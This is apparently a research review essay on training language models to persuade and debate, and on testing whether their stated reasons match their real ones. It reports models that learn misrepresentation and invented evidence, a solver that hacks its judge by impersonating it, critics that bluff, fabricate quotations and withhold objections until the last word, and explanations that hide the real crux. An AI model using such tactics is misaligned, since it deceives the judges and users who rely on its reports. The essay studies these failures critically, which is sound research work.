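In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then simulated twenty people with different biographies, each of whom commented on both messages and chose one.

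The simpler training method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate the message that the majority preferred and the reasoning that preceded it. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. The two messages competed, but the format allowed no replies, so a false claim could not be rebutted.

Trained models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of their contests against untrained models. El and Zou also tested one trained model's sales pitches on people, who preferred them to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This was close to the model's 55.9% win rate in simulation, so it had learned more than the quirks of its simulated audience.

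Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
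| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which make these changes sound larger than they are. The largest, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, took Qwen from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. In sales, Qwen's largest increase in misrepresentation was 57.1%, or about five or six extra pitches in 1,024. El and Zou checked GPT-4o's judgements by hand on only ten flagged and ten unflagged messages for each behaviour. This is too few to rule out a false alarm rate of several per cent, which would produce more false flags than correct ones if the true rate were 1%.

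Their abstract also pairs results from different models. It sets a 4.9-point gain in vote share from Llama beside a 22.3% increase in disinformation from Qwen. The Llama run that gained those votes produced 26.2% more disinformation, so the mismatch does not exaggerate the trade-off here. But such pairs don't show how much harm accompanied a particular gain.

The pattern has exceptions. Llama produced less disinformation on social media after training, although its posts became more popular. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles (age, income and similar facts), disinformation in elections did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Only misrepresentation in sales and populism in elections showed average increases that held for both kinds of audience and did not depend on one model.

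Of these two, populism is closer to hiding cruxes, because it need not involve a false statement. In one example, the model called a candidate a "defender of our Constitution" before training, and afterward wrote that the candidate opposed the radical progressive left's assault on the Constitution. The model had learned which themes an audience responds to, much as a debater learns to find a judge's deciding issue. In sales, by contrast, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description never mentioned the material. El and Zou could detect this invention by comparing the pitch with its source, but that comparison would not reveal the model's own assessment of whether the watch case was worth buying, or the reasons for it.

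### Persuasion through more information

Cheng and You (2025) report a more encouraging outcome in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to argue for assigned claims taken from online debates and other collections. The listener was a larger Llama model that rated its support for each claim from 1 to 7. The reward depended on how far that rating moved towards the claim.

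Over three rounds of argument, training raised the average gain from 0.21 to 0.38 points, close to the 0.42 of an untrained model more than twice the size. With a single message, the gain rose only from −0.01 to 0.03. Training also helped with listeners that weren't used in training. A Mistral listener moved by up to 1.67 points instead of 1.34, and a Qwen listener by up to 0.87 instead of 0.80.

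Cheng and You say that the trained models learned to persuade by including more information and "providing more calibration". In one of their examples, the claim is that children under 16 should be allowed smartphones and social media. The untrained model repeated nearly the same sentences in every round. A listener would learn more from the trained model, which gave several distinct reasons and conceded that too much screen time can harm children.

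Only a few transcripts like this one support this claim, because Cheng and You did not check whether the added information was true. Another transcript concerns the claim that ice melts when heated. The untrained model's short answer left the listener neutral. A trained model wrote several paragraphs about molecular energy, salt and pressure. This longer answer persuaded the listener to begin agreeing, even though it falsely said that continued heating gradually raises ice's melting point.

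The prompt made this more likely, because it told the listener that the speaker would use information objectively. Cheng and You also had a model label the persuasion strategies in the speeches, and the most common were "evidence", "credibility" and "impact". Those labels describe the form of an argument, so an invented study would be labeled "evidence" just as a real one would.

Unlike the courtroom experiment, their set-up required the speaker to state its own opinion of the claim before writing each argument. In principle, a researcher could compare this opinion with the speech that followed. But the speaker had just confirmed that it would argue for the claim, so the opinion may have been part of the role it was playing. The published analysis also concentrates on the speeches and the listener's ratings.

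A much larger study suggests that models can give more information while becoming less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Some models had received extra training for persuasion, which made them up to 51% more persuasive. Prompting made models up to 27% more persuasive. Both methods worked by getting the models to give more information. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that the methods that increased persuasion systematically reduced accuracy.

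This makes it risky to treat Cheng and You's result as the opposite of the courtroom one. The prosecutors also gave more details as they trained, including names, dates and documents. Wei and colleagues could tell that these details were false because they had the evidence list. Without it, a reader of the transcripts might have concluded that training taught the models to argue from more detailed evidence.

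### An earlier warning and its flaws

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on a reward learned from people's ratings. In one task, models answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers. Human judges, who had three minutes per question, approved more of the answers after the models were trained, although accuracy barely improved. The share of wrong answers that judges approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Wen and colleagues found that the models had learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence.

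In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found two faults in the training that make these results hard to interpret. The program cut each story so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained, so the model usually couldn't know the right answer. The reward model, which stood in for the human raters during training, was never given the story and therefore couldn't reward the model for being right.

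Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the training with the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but restored the two faults, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, but the newer model or another change seems to have prevented the original decline. They did not repeat the tests with human judges, so we don't know how often the model trained with the full stories would have misled people when it was wrong.

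### What separates the better outcomes from the worse

The repaired experiment suggests that the effect of training depends heavily on whether honest argument can succeed. With the whole story available, the model could find the right answer and the reward model could identify good support for it, so training improved accuracy. When most questions were unanswerable, training could only make the arguments sound better.

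The Old Bailey prosecutors had real evidence, but the stubborn juror discounted it. They fabricated more evidence when facing this juror than when facing the neutral one, which fits the idea that models invent support when their honest case won't persuade the listener. A model can also gain by hiding its crux when the listener discounts it, as when the council thinks little of the old corrosion report.

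A listener's ability to check claims should also matter. The juror could not consult the evidence and was told to believe whatever the prosecutor revealed. In the sales and election contests, no one could contradict a false message before the audience chose. Giving the juror the evidence, or adding an opponent who has read it, would make an invented confession much riskier, though it would do less to expose a decoy.

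The strength of the training differed too. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the juror became almost certain, whereas Cheng and You's trained model gained less than a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale against its original listener. Milder training may have had less opportunity to teach misconduct. No experiment has varied the strength of the training, the listener's access to evidence and how hard the listener is to persuade one at a time, so their separate effects are uncertain. The penalty gives the clearest evidence that the content of the reward matters, because the same small models behaved much better in the same trials once misconduct was penalized.

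None of these studies ran a counterfactual test on the evidence, so none measured operative reasons. In the theft case, the prosecutor model's real grounds might have been the clothes under the bed or the defendants' denials, or the model might have had no settled view of their guilt.

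## Models rewarded for beating an opponent before a judge

The jurors in the Old Bailey experiment heard only from the prosecutor. Debate training adds an opponent, whose rebuttals should in theory make lying a losing strategy. Researchers have tested this mainly on problems with known answers, where they can check whether training makes models more accurate.

Besides right answers, we might want a debate to produce honest critiques, in which an opponent objects only to what it thinks is wrong, and we might want each model to disclose its crux. Suppose a student remembers the answer to an equation from a textbook and writes out a correct solution. A classmate invents an error in the working, but the teacher sees through it and gives full marks. The answer is right, but the critique is dishonest and the student hasn't disclosed that the answer came from a textbook.

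### Training a solver against a critic

Early debate training assigned models a side to argue, as school tournaments do. In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained models to debate reading questions with two possible answers, and assigned each debater the wrong answer half the time. Training models against copies of themselves improved the judge's accuracy, but this doesn't show that the debaters would choose the right answer themselves.

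In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the model choose its own answer. A solver writes a solution to a competition maths problem, a critic responds to it, and a judge decides whether the solver's final answer is correct. One model, of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both solver and critic and learns from both roles. Each player can reason privately before writing.

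The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that the researchers kept fixed during training. On its own, it solves about two thirds of the problems. The solver starts slightly below that level but soon overtakes the judge, which then supervises a stronger model.

The judge rules eight times on each exchange. The solver's reward is the share of rulings in its favour, and the critic's is the remaining share. If six of the eight rulings favour the solver, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Kenton and colleagues kept the true answers out of this training and used them only to measure accuracy. For comparison, they trained one solver on the judge's rulings without a critic, and another directly on the true answers.

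| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The gain is small but probably real. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that the peak was higher with a critic, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

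The difference after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without the true answers cannot tell when to stop training. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a critic, the judge's performance stayed stable for much longer and the solver kept its accuracy.

The solver without a critic had learned to hack the judge. Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments written as if by the judge or an opponent. In one puzzle, a secretary types letters from a pile while new ones arrive. The solver wrongly assumed that the last letter would arrive before she resumed typing. It wrote that its imaginary opponent "can't find flaws" and predicted an "easy win". The judge accepted the wrong answer. During training, the judge's replies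 shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Such tricks may also carry over easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on a fifth of the data, a solver rewarded for true answers did noticeably worse on unfamiliar problems, while skill at convincing the judge carried over better. They suggest this is because a judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A way of hiding cruxes that worked on one judge might carry over for the same reason, but they did not test this.

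With a critic, the solver no longer impersonated the judge, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic therefore helped produce right answers, but it put less pressure on the solver to reveal its reasons, because the judge ruled only on the final answer. A solver that guessed the answer from a pattern and then wrote a tidy derivation would earn the full reward if the judge accepted the answer.

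### How the critic stopped conceding

Early in training, the critic frequently conceded that a solution was correct. By the end, it rarely did.

The reward gives the critic little reason to concede. If the critic agrees with a correct solution and all eight rulings favour the solver, it receives nothing. If a baseless objection changes one of those rulings, it receives 0.125. False objections carry no penalty, so even a critic that is certain the solution is right loses nothing by objecting, unless the objection makes the judge more favourable to the solver.

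The critic's instructions made no difference to how it behaved after training. One set called the critic an honest broker, told it that "your primary duty is to the truth, not to winning at any cost", and asked it to confirm correct solutions and point out only errors that affected the answer. The other asked for the strongest evidence against the solution and told the critic not to suggest that the solution was correct.

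Training also overrode bad instructions. Kenton and colleagues told the solver to deceive the judge with a wrong answer, but it learned during training to ignore that instruction and solve the problem, because right answers won more often. Guidance likewise failed to restrain the Old Bailey prosecutors once training began. Models would probably also learn to ignore an instruction to name their crux if naming it lost them votes.

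The trained critic often found real gaps, where the solver had skipped a step or left one unjustified. In one problem, the solver had to minimise an expression and assumed that a quantity could be as low as about 3.62. The critic replied that at this value a cubic equation has only one real root, but the problem needs three. The judge checked the point and correctly ruled against the solver.

This critique was honest and useful, and it exposed something close to a crux. The solver's written argument depended on that value being attainable, so showing that it wasn't refuted the argument. In mathematics, an opponent who looks for a fatal error will often expose what a proof depends on. But the solver's confidence may have come from something else, such as a similar problem it had seen before. In that case, the critic would have refuted the proof without finding the crux.

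In another exchange, the critic attacked a correct solution to a problem about logarithms. It claimed to have found a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from its instructions. The objection concerned a special case that the solver had checked separately, and the judge rejected it. The critic presented this objection as decisive, so it was a decoy reason if the critic's own assessment did not rest on it. The transcript is not enough to tell whether the assessment rested on it, because the critic may have sincerely misunderstood the solution.

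The critic also learned to quibble about wording, for instance by asking whether a problem allowed complex numbers. Such objections sometimes won a few of the eight rulings but rarely a majority.

### Word limits and weaker judges

In preliminary experiments without a word limit, the critic's responses grew longer and it won almost every exchange, because the judge tended to believe longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward when it exceeded the limit. This stabilised training, although critics allowed 150 words became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

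A word limit may leave the critic without enough room to explain a subtle error. It could also make a model more or less likely to reveal its crux. A hundred words leave little room to bury one consideration among ten others, or to explain why an unimpressive piece of evidence deserves trust. An engineer with a strict word limit might drop the old corrosion report because the cost argument takes less explaining.

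The critic became more dishonest when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, so the judge could hardly solve the problems itself. The critic then mainly bluffed, and this easily swayed the judge. It routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question.

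Letting the solver reply made this judge more reliable. The solver became nearly as accurate as it was under the stronger judge with a single critique. But it also began to write in capitals and accuse the critic. The extra turn therefore improved the answers without making the argument more honest. Preliminary experiments with the stronger judge showed no advantage from adding a reply.

Another test showed even more clearly that a solver's answers can improve without honest critiques. Kenton and colleagues told the critic to mislead the weakened judge whether or not the solution was correct. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge performed worse. The solver's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

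Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a commentary also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, accept this separation. They plan to keep only the solver's first response after training, so they mostly do not care what the critic says as long as it improves that response. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer and say that it may lie even when the debate is working as intended. They do worry about its bold type, capitals and demands that the judge rule against the solver, because restraining these tricks might also suppress useful criticism.

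This defence is reasonable if the critic's habits disappear when developers discard its speeches. But the solver and critic are the same model, so training on successful false objections changes the parameters that later produce answers for users. The model might learn to bluff only as the critic, or it might become more willing to bluff in general. Kenton and colleagues leave the effects of debate training on deception and persuasion to future work.

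### Knowing the answer and convincing the judge

The critic seems to have stopped improving about a quarter of the way through training. To find out whether it could have done better, Kenton and colleagues kept the solver fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. In one version, they rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well on new problems.

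In the other version, the critic earned a reward when the judge reached the right verdict. It could therefore gain by supporting correct solutions as well as by attacking wrong ones, but it learned slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or the critic's arguments may have changed them too rarely. The researchers did not establish which.

Rewarding honesty may therefore not be enough. Even a critic that has the correct answer and argues for it may struggle to explain it convincingly. A model that openly states its crux could also fail to persuade a judge that has already settled on an answer.

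The classification result also makes it less likely that the ordinary critic stopped conceding because it could never have recognised a correct solution. It does not prove that the critic knew a solution was correct each time it wrongly objected, because the researchers had trained the other critic specifically to classify. They could test this by asking the ordinary critic for a verdict when the verdict had no consequences, then comparing it with what the critic said in the debate.

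### Agreeing first and attacking last

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on easier maths problems, in which the critic also learned to exploit the judge. The experiment used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as solver and critic, and in its main version a much smaller Llama model as judge. The solver's accuracy on new problems rose during training. With the smaller judge, its final accuracy was between that of a solver trained without a critic and one trained on true answers.

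The judge, however, increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn almost every solution in harsh, emotional language, repeatedly calling it incomplete or inadequate whether or not it contained an error. A stronger judge also came to reject more correct solutions, but more gradually.

In a longer version, the solver replied to the first critique and the critic then spoke again. The critic learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, which left the solver with no objection to answer. After the solver replied, the critic declared the solution incorrect, when the solver could no longer respond.

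The researchers blamed the critic's reward and its place in the speaking order. The critic was always rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong and never for being honest, so it had an incentive to attack correct solutions. It also spoke last, so the solver couldn't reply. Giving the solver the last word would make false objections riskier but wouldn't remove the incentive to make them. A critic rewarded for accuracy could speak last without doing much harm. Human tournaments address the problem of unanswered attacks by forbidding new arguments in the final speeches.

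Speaking last can be an advantage even for models not trained to debate. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models argue about moral dilemmas and other subjective questions. In one format, the second speaker could read the first speaker's latest argument before responding and had the final word. In five of six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain.

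The delayed attack makes concessions hard to interpret. In the longer version, the critic often agreed with the solver, but it did so to keep the solver from defending itself. If judges rewarded early disclosure of cruxes, a debater might similarly name a harmless crux at first and bring up something else at the end.

The solver probably improved even though the judge rejected so many correct solutions because the training compared several attempts at the same problem and reinforced those that did better than average. If the judge rejected 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones, for example, correct solutions would still receive a higher average reward. Even very unfair criticism can therefore give the solver a useful signal.

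The experiment's findings conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues on whether debate keeps the judge reliable. They attribute the difference partly to the easier problems, which the model had nearly mastered before training. To leave room for improvement, the other researchers had to limit how much it could reason. The judges and length limits also differed, and each version was run only once, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. In both experiments, the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to attack correct solutions.

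### Whether the critic needs training

If training a critic to win teaches it to stop conceding, developers might do better not to train it. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this idea without training any model. For each question, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, then imitated training by favouring whichever text did best with the judge.

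The method, called best-of-n, draws n texts from the pool and keeps the most successful one. With 50 critiques, a single random draw picks the most damaging one 2% of the time. Keeping the best of ten draws raises this to 1 − (49/50)^10, or about 18%. Raising n imitates stronger training, and the researchers can raise it separately for the solver and the critic.

Favouring the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on programming problems. Adding an unoptimised critic removed this effect, which suggests that longer debates can resist judge hacking. A further reply from the solver raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs.

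Optimising the critic made almost no difference to accuracy. If this holds for real training, developers could get most of the benefit from a critic that has never learned to bluff. But Arcadia Alignment's main analysis used only 28 questions, too few to detect small benefits. Best-of-n also only chooses among texts that a model already produces, whereas training can teach the model new tricks that work on many questions.

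Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary experiments. Training a solver against a frozen critic worked no better than training it without one, and allowing draws did not help either. They concluded that the critic had to learn alongside the solver. Perhaps an untrained critic can handle a lightly optimised solver, but a long training run lets the solver find weaknesses the critic never learns to address.

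*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied untrained critics that could agree or disagree with a solution. It compared how well the judge did with a critic and in consultancy, where only the solver spoke. The table gives the gain over consultancy on a 100-point score for telling right solutions from wrong ones. It also shows how often the judge had done its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

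| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from critic | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

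The critic helped only when it recognised correct solutions better than the judge did and the judge checked its claims. Neither condition held in the last two pairings, and the judge checked less after a critic had spoken. This pattern is plausible but not established, because there were only five pairings. The first pairing's gain also fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions.

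These critics agreed far more readily than the trained ones. They wrongly objected to a correct solution in at most 1.7% of debates about visual puzzles and in 3.0% to 10.7% of debates about code. They endorsed wrong solutions more often than they objected to correct ones. The tasks and models differ from those in the training experiments, but the contrast supports the idea that rewarding critics for winning makes them unwilling to agree.

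Critics can also fail to expose a crux because they accept the solver's framing. They had done so in 85 to 100% of the wrong endorsements that Elasky and colleagues reviewed. In a visual puzzle, for example, the critic might check whether the solver had applied a rule correctly but not whether the rule itself was right. An AI reviewer classified these errors and no human checked its work, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

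An opponent that accepts the other side's framing tends to look for cruxes only within it. If the bridge model presents closure as a question of cost, the opponent will dispute the repair estimate without raising corrosion. When both debaters are copies of one model, they may also share assumptions that neither questions.

Elasky and colleagues suggest rewarding critics for independent tests, small counterexamples and explicit statements of which premise would change the verdict. The last suggestion is close to crux disclosure, but the premise that would change the verdict may not be the one that would change the critic's own mind. The two are more likely to be the same when the critic has freely chosen whether to agree.

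### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Prover-estimator debate encourages the estimator to be honest by reducing its reward when its probabilities are wrong. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to play both roles on questions about long passages. They penalised the estimator by the square of its error, so an estimator that always output 0.5 would lose 0.25 on every subclaim, true or false. They rewarded the prover for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

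The models learned almost nothing. The estimator's errors fluctuated without a clear trend, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover barely changed during training. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims drifted from the original question, and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 0.5.

Guan and Hou conclude that a game with good incentives may still be too hard for models to learn. The warning is fair, but they used only shallow debates and models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days. They did not measure whether provers hid flaws in obfuscated arguments. Models that cannot break a question into relevant parts also give little evidence about whether stronger models would be honest.

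### Choosing a side to suit the judge

In most of these experiments, the game determined which side the critic argued. Carro and colleagues instead studied which side models choose for themselves. They asked four models subjective questions several times in different words, and kept 145 on which every model held a stable view. They then asked each model to choose a side to defend before a judge whose described personality conflicted with its view. In one case, a model that put doing one's duty above retribution faced a judge described as vindictive.

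The models often switched to the side that the judge seemed likely to favour, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. Having an opponent did not consistently keep them closer to their own views. The two GPT models switched more often in debate, while two other models switched more often in consultancy, where a model argues without an opponent. None of them had been trained to debate, so the prospect of persuading a particular judge was enough to change what they argued.

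A model that switches sides hides its view as well as its crux, but switching also seemed to make the models less persuasive. All four models won more often when they defended their original views, in both debate and consultancy. The judge in the actual debates was instructed to be objective and did not play the described personality. The higher win rates are encouraging because they suggest that a reward for winning would favour models that argue for what they believe.

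Another possible explanation is that the judge, itself a language model, shared many of the debaters' views. The debaters would then win more often when arguing for the side they believed, even if sincerity did nothing to improve their arguments. The judge tended to choose the same side of a question whoever defended it, with about 85% agreement across repeated debates. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's prior beliefs probably influenced its decisions.

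A separate comparison supports this caution. Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared pairs of arguments by the same debater, one for the debater's original view and one against it, and generally rated the one against it as clearer and more relevant. Judges who reward clear, well-supported arguments could therefore favour insincere ones. The researchers did not check whether debaters won with the reasons behind their own views.

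## How to test whether a model names its real crux

Carro and colleagues knew which side each model believed, but not what the belief depended on. Finding that out requires a counterfactual test. Researchers have built several, but have run them mostly on models that were answering questions, so we know more about how to look for a hidden crux than about whether persuasion training produces one.

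### The steps of a counterfactual test

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether the bridge model relies on the corrosion report. She gives it the file and records its answer 20 times, because single answers vary. It recommends closure 19 times. She then asks what would have to be different for it to recommend keeping the bridge open, and it names the report. Next she removes the report from the file and asks for 20 more recommendations, each in a new conversation so that the model can't repeat its earlier answer. If it now recommends closure only 4 times, its answer depended on the report.

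The drop could also come from the act of editing the file. To check, she makes an irrelevant edit, such as deleting a passage of the same length about the paint. In a separate test, she deletes the same kind of evidence about something else, such as a corrosion report on a different bridge in the file. If either edit lowers the count nearly as much, the model is probably reacting to the editing and not to the loss of evidence about this bridge.

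If removing the report changes nothing, the report may be a decoy, or the file may contain a second report that is just as good. She could find out which by removing both.

The model's answer to the second question has to be specific, because a reason like "safety" is compatible with almost any later recommendation. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) shows this problem in four models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The models appealed to expected value in 92% to 100% of their rationales, which revealed little about why their decisions differed. Edits that should have reversed these decisions did so 59 to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Some factors that strongly affected the decisions never appeared in the explanations.

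### Supplying the fact a model called missing

The closest existing test is in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026). Small open models read several short profiles and chose the one that answered a question, then named the rival they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. When the question was which film's director died later, Llama-3.1-8B wrote that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death.

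Rastogi added a sentence to that profile stating that the director died in 2010, and the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. It did not switch when he added an irrelevant sentence about a Chilean football season, or when he added either sentence to the profile of a third film it had not mentioned. The sentence about the director's death was untrue of this film, but the model's only stated objection was that the information was missing.

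For each of the two sentences, the table gives the number of cases in which only that sentence led the model to choose the edited profile. The odds ratio is the first number divided by the second.

| Models and options | Edited profile | Only the missing fact worked | Only the irrelevant sentence worked | Odds ratio | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three, four options | Rejected rival | 25 | 7 | 3.57 | Yes |
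| Original three, four options | Unmentioned option | 17 | 6 | 2.83 | No |
| Three new models, four options | Rejected rival | 10 | 6 | 1.67 | No |
| Three new models, four options | Unmentioned option | 13 | 4 | 3.25 | No |
| Original three, six options | Rejected rival | 32 | 15 | 2.13 | No |
| Original three, six options | Unmentioned option | 22 | 5 | 4.40 | Yes |

The correction accounts for the dozen comparisons Rastogi made. The odds ratio of 3.57 is the most reliable result because it stays significant whichever of the three models he leaves out. The odds ratio of 4.40 depends on one model. Neither effect replicated on the new models, although that run may have been too small to detect them.

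An odds ratio of 3.57 also makes the effect sound larger than it is. Supplying the missing fact changed the model's choice in 18 more cases than the comparison did, out of about 380, or roughly 5%. In some of the other cases, the model may have sincerely objected to the missing fact and still kept its choice once the fact was supplied. For example, a film whose profile lacks a date may still be the wrong answer after the date is added.

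The strongest result came from the control, an irrelevant sentence. In the six-option run, this sentence drew the model's choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected rival than to the unmentioned option, by 36 cases to 9. The rival is usually the model's second choice, so any change to its profile may tip the answer more easily. Without this control, part of the effect would have looked like evidence that the model had named its real reason.

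In a pilot with 40 questions, models gave a reason for rejecting a particular rival in 20.8% of cases without being asked and in 72.5% when asked. Their accuracy was about the same either way. So models often leave out a reason even when they have nothing to gain by hiding it. Asking doesn't guarantee a good reason, since about 32% of the specific complaints were about facts that were already in the profile.

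A bug in Rastogi's software also nearly changed the conclusions. In 17.1% of the answers he could check, the software had recorded the model as choosing an option it was rejecting. If he hadn't fixed this, six comparisons would have passed the statistical correction instead of four. Another weakness is that the two inserted sentences differed in how naturally they fitted the text. In the third of cases where they were most alike in this respect, the 3.57 fell to 2.00, which could be chance. Rastogi concludes that we still don't know whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions.

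### Planted biases and measured effects

Earlier researchers planted a reason for the model's answer so that they would know what the real reason was. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models then tended to choose the first option, and that their explanations gave other reasons for the choice.

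This was an important early demonstration that a plausible explanation can be false, but the method is becoming less useful because newer models increasingly resist such tricks. When a bias doesn't affect the answer, researchers can't tell whether the model would have mentioned it if it had. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it had no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

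In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measured how considerations already present in a question influence a model's answer. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

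For each consideration, another model rewrites the question with that consideration changed or removed. Matton and colleagues measure how much this changes the distribution of answers using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which multiplies each answer's new probability by the logarithm of the new probability over the old one and adds the results. In the bridge example, removing the corrosion report lowers closure from 95% to 20%, which gives 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.95) + 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.05), or about 1.9. An edit that lowered closure only to 90% would score 0.02. Faithfulness is the correlation between these effects and how often the explanations present each consideration as an influence on the answer.

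One medical question produced something very close to a hidden crux with decoys. It described a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and asked how to manage her condition long term. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers (0.32), but the explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, whose effects were only 0.07 and 0.10.

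Across 30 medical questions, the correlation was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are old, and the estimates are imprecise, with a plausible range for Claude of 0.01 to 0.59. On a set of questions about social stereotypes, part of the mismatch seemed to come from safety training. The GPT models declined to say which of two men was incompetent and gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. When the researchers removed the detail that one man was rich and the other poor, the models often picked one of them, although the question was no less ambiguous.

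Matton and colleagues change one consideration at a time, so they would miss a crux made of two redundant reports, because changing one leaves the other to support the answer. They also measure influence, and a consideration can influence an answer without being its crux. An explanation that listed the crux among many lesser reasons could still get credit for mentioning it, unless someone recorded which reason the model presented as decisive.

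### Predicting a model's other answers

An explanation that names the real crux should help a reader predict the model's answer when the facts change. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two respects. A second model received the first model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, with and without the explanation.

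The predictions for GPT-5.2 were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.1% with them, so the explanations removed about 35% of the errors. This reduction ranged from 11 to 37% across the 18 models, so every model's explanations contained some useful information about its behaviour.

To test how much of that information was self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The share of errors removed fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by even less for the other families. Most of the benefit apparently comes from having a sensible argument for the answer, whoever wrote it. The gap of a few points is still good evidence that models know something about themselves that an outsider doesn't.

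Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every predictor. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car with failed brakes should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, so the principle it cited wasn't its real reason, at least in this pair of cases.

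This test catches a decoy only if the second case changes something relevant to the stated reason. Suppose the bridge model argues from cost and the test cases vary the repair bill. A reader will expect the recommendation to change with the bill and will see that it doesn't. If the cases vary only the length of the detour, the reader may see nothing wrong with the same explanation. Mayne and colleagues also tested models that had no reason to hide anything, and they leave open whether the results carry over to models that do.

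### Where a model thinks its answer would change

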